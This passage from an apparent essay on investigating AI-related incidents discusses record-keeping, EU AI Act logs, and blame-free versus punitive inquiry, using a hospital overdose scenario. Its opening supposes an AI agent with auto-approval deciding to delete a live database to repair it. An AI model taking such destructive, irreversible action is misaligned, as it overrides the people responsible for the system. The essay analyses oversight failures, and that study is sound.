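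Suppose an engineer in a hurry lets an agent use the engineer's account, which can delete anything, and turns on automatic approval to avoid the prompts. The agent concludes that the quickest way to repair a database is to delete it and build a new one.

"User error" is a true but incomplete explanation of this incident. The database would have survived if the engineer had left either setting alone. But a company that lets one hurried person switch off both safeguards is relying on that person's judgement alone. If the company had required a colleague to agree before any agent got access to live systems, the database would probably have survived too, which would make the company's own rules as much a but-for cause as the engineer's haste.

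### What an investigator needs to know

All the distinctions between arrangements are useless to an investigator who cannot find out which one was in place. For the overdose, the hospital would need to have kept at least these records:

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How did the two safeguards connect that day? | The settings and software versions in use, including the alert threshold |
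| Did the automated control work? | What it received, what it put out and when |
| What could the pharmacist see? | The screen as it looked at the time |
| What did the pharmacist do? | When the order was open, for how long, and the decision, including a decision to leave it alone |
| Could the pharmacist still have prevented the harm? | When the valve seized, and whether anyone could have disconnected the pump |
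| Would an attentive pharmacist have caught the error? | The workload that hour, and how often pharmacists catch planted overdoses |
| Who knew about the weakness? | Complaints, earlier near misses, and the name of whoever accepted the risk |

The logs that Article 26 will require come from the AI system itself, so they mostly answer the second question and perhaps part of the first. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies think an organisation chart is enough to prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the events that should trigger intervention, and a route for escalating problems.

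Six months is also a short time. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting, so a company that kept such logs only for the Act's minimum period would already have deleted them. (The Act's rule for high-risk systems would not normally cover a general chatbot, but a hospital's mistakes can take just as long to come to light.)

Good records of the reviewer are harder to collect fairly. A log can show that an order was open for 30 seconds, but not that the pharmacist read it. Filming the pharmacist's face would add a little more evidence, but would place a considerable burden on the pharmacist. It would also bias the investigation towards the pharmacist, because the hospital would have hours of film of one employee and perhaps only a line of minutes on the committee's choice of alert threshold. A hospital that films its pharmacists should at least record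 its managers' decisions with the same care.

The organisation under investigation usually holds the evidence and may withhold it, as Tesla did with crash data in *Benavides*. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to give someone else a copy of the relevant records soon after a serious incident.

### Learning from mistakes and punishing them

Even complete records do not show what a reviewer was thinking, and a pharmacist who expects to lose their job has good reason not to say. Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from assigning blame. US law, for instance, keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil trials for damages. Pilots can also report their own accidental mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty if they report promptly.

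Suppose the AI system proposes 1,000 overdoses in a year and the pharmacists miss 100. Nurses catch nearly all of those at the bedside. If staff report every miss, the hospital knows that its pharmacists miss 10% of these overdoses. If staff fear discipline and report only 30, the hospital thinks the figure is 3% and may decide that its pharmacists can handle more orders.

But, as Thompson complained about the September 11 commission, an investigation that never blames anyone can also protect people who deserve blame. A manager who read five complaints about the workload and did nothing has not made an honest mistake, and promising a blame-free investigation would protect that manager. Companies also don't always learn without the threat of punishment. Uber knew that its operators used phones at the wheel and still kept leaving them alone in the cars.

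The better course is probably to protect some conduct and punish other conduct. A pharmacist who reports having missed an overdose should not face discipline for the miss, unless they deliberately stopped looking. The hospital should face penalties if it hides or destroys records, fails to report, or leaves a known danger in place. The threat of a penalty can change what the hospital does in these cases because they are all choices.

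This still leaves a conflict over what witnesses tell investigators. If the pharmacist's candid account can reach the patient's lawyers, the next pharmacist will say less, but withholding it may deprive the patient of the best evidence of what went wrong. One compromise is to keep staff statements confidential but give the patient all the logs, settings and minutes, which date from before anyone had a reason to be careful about what they said.
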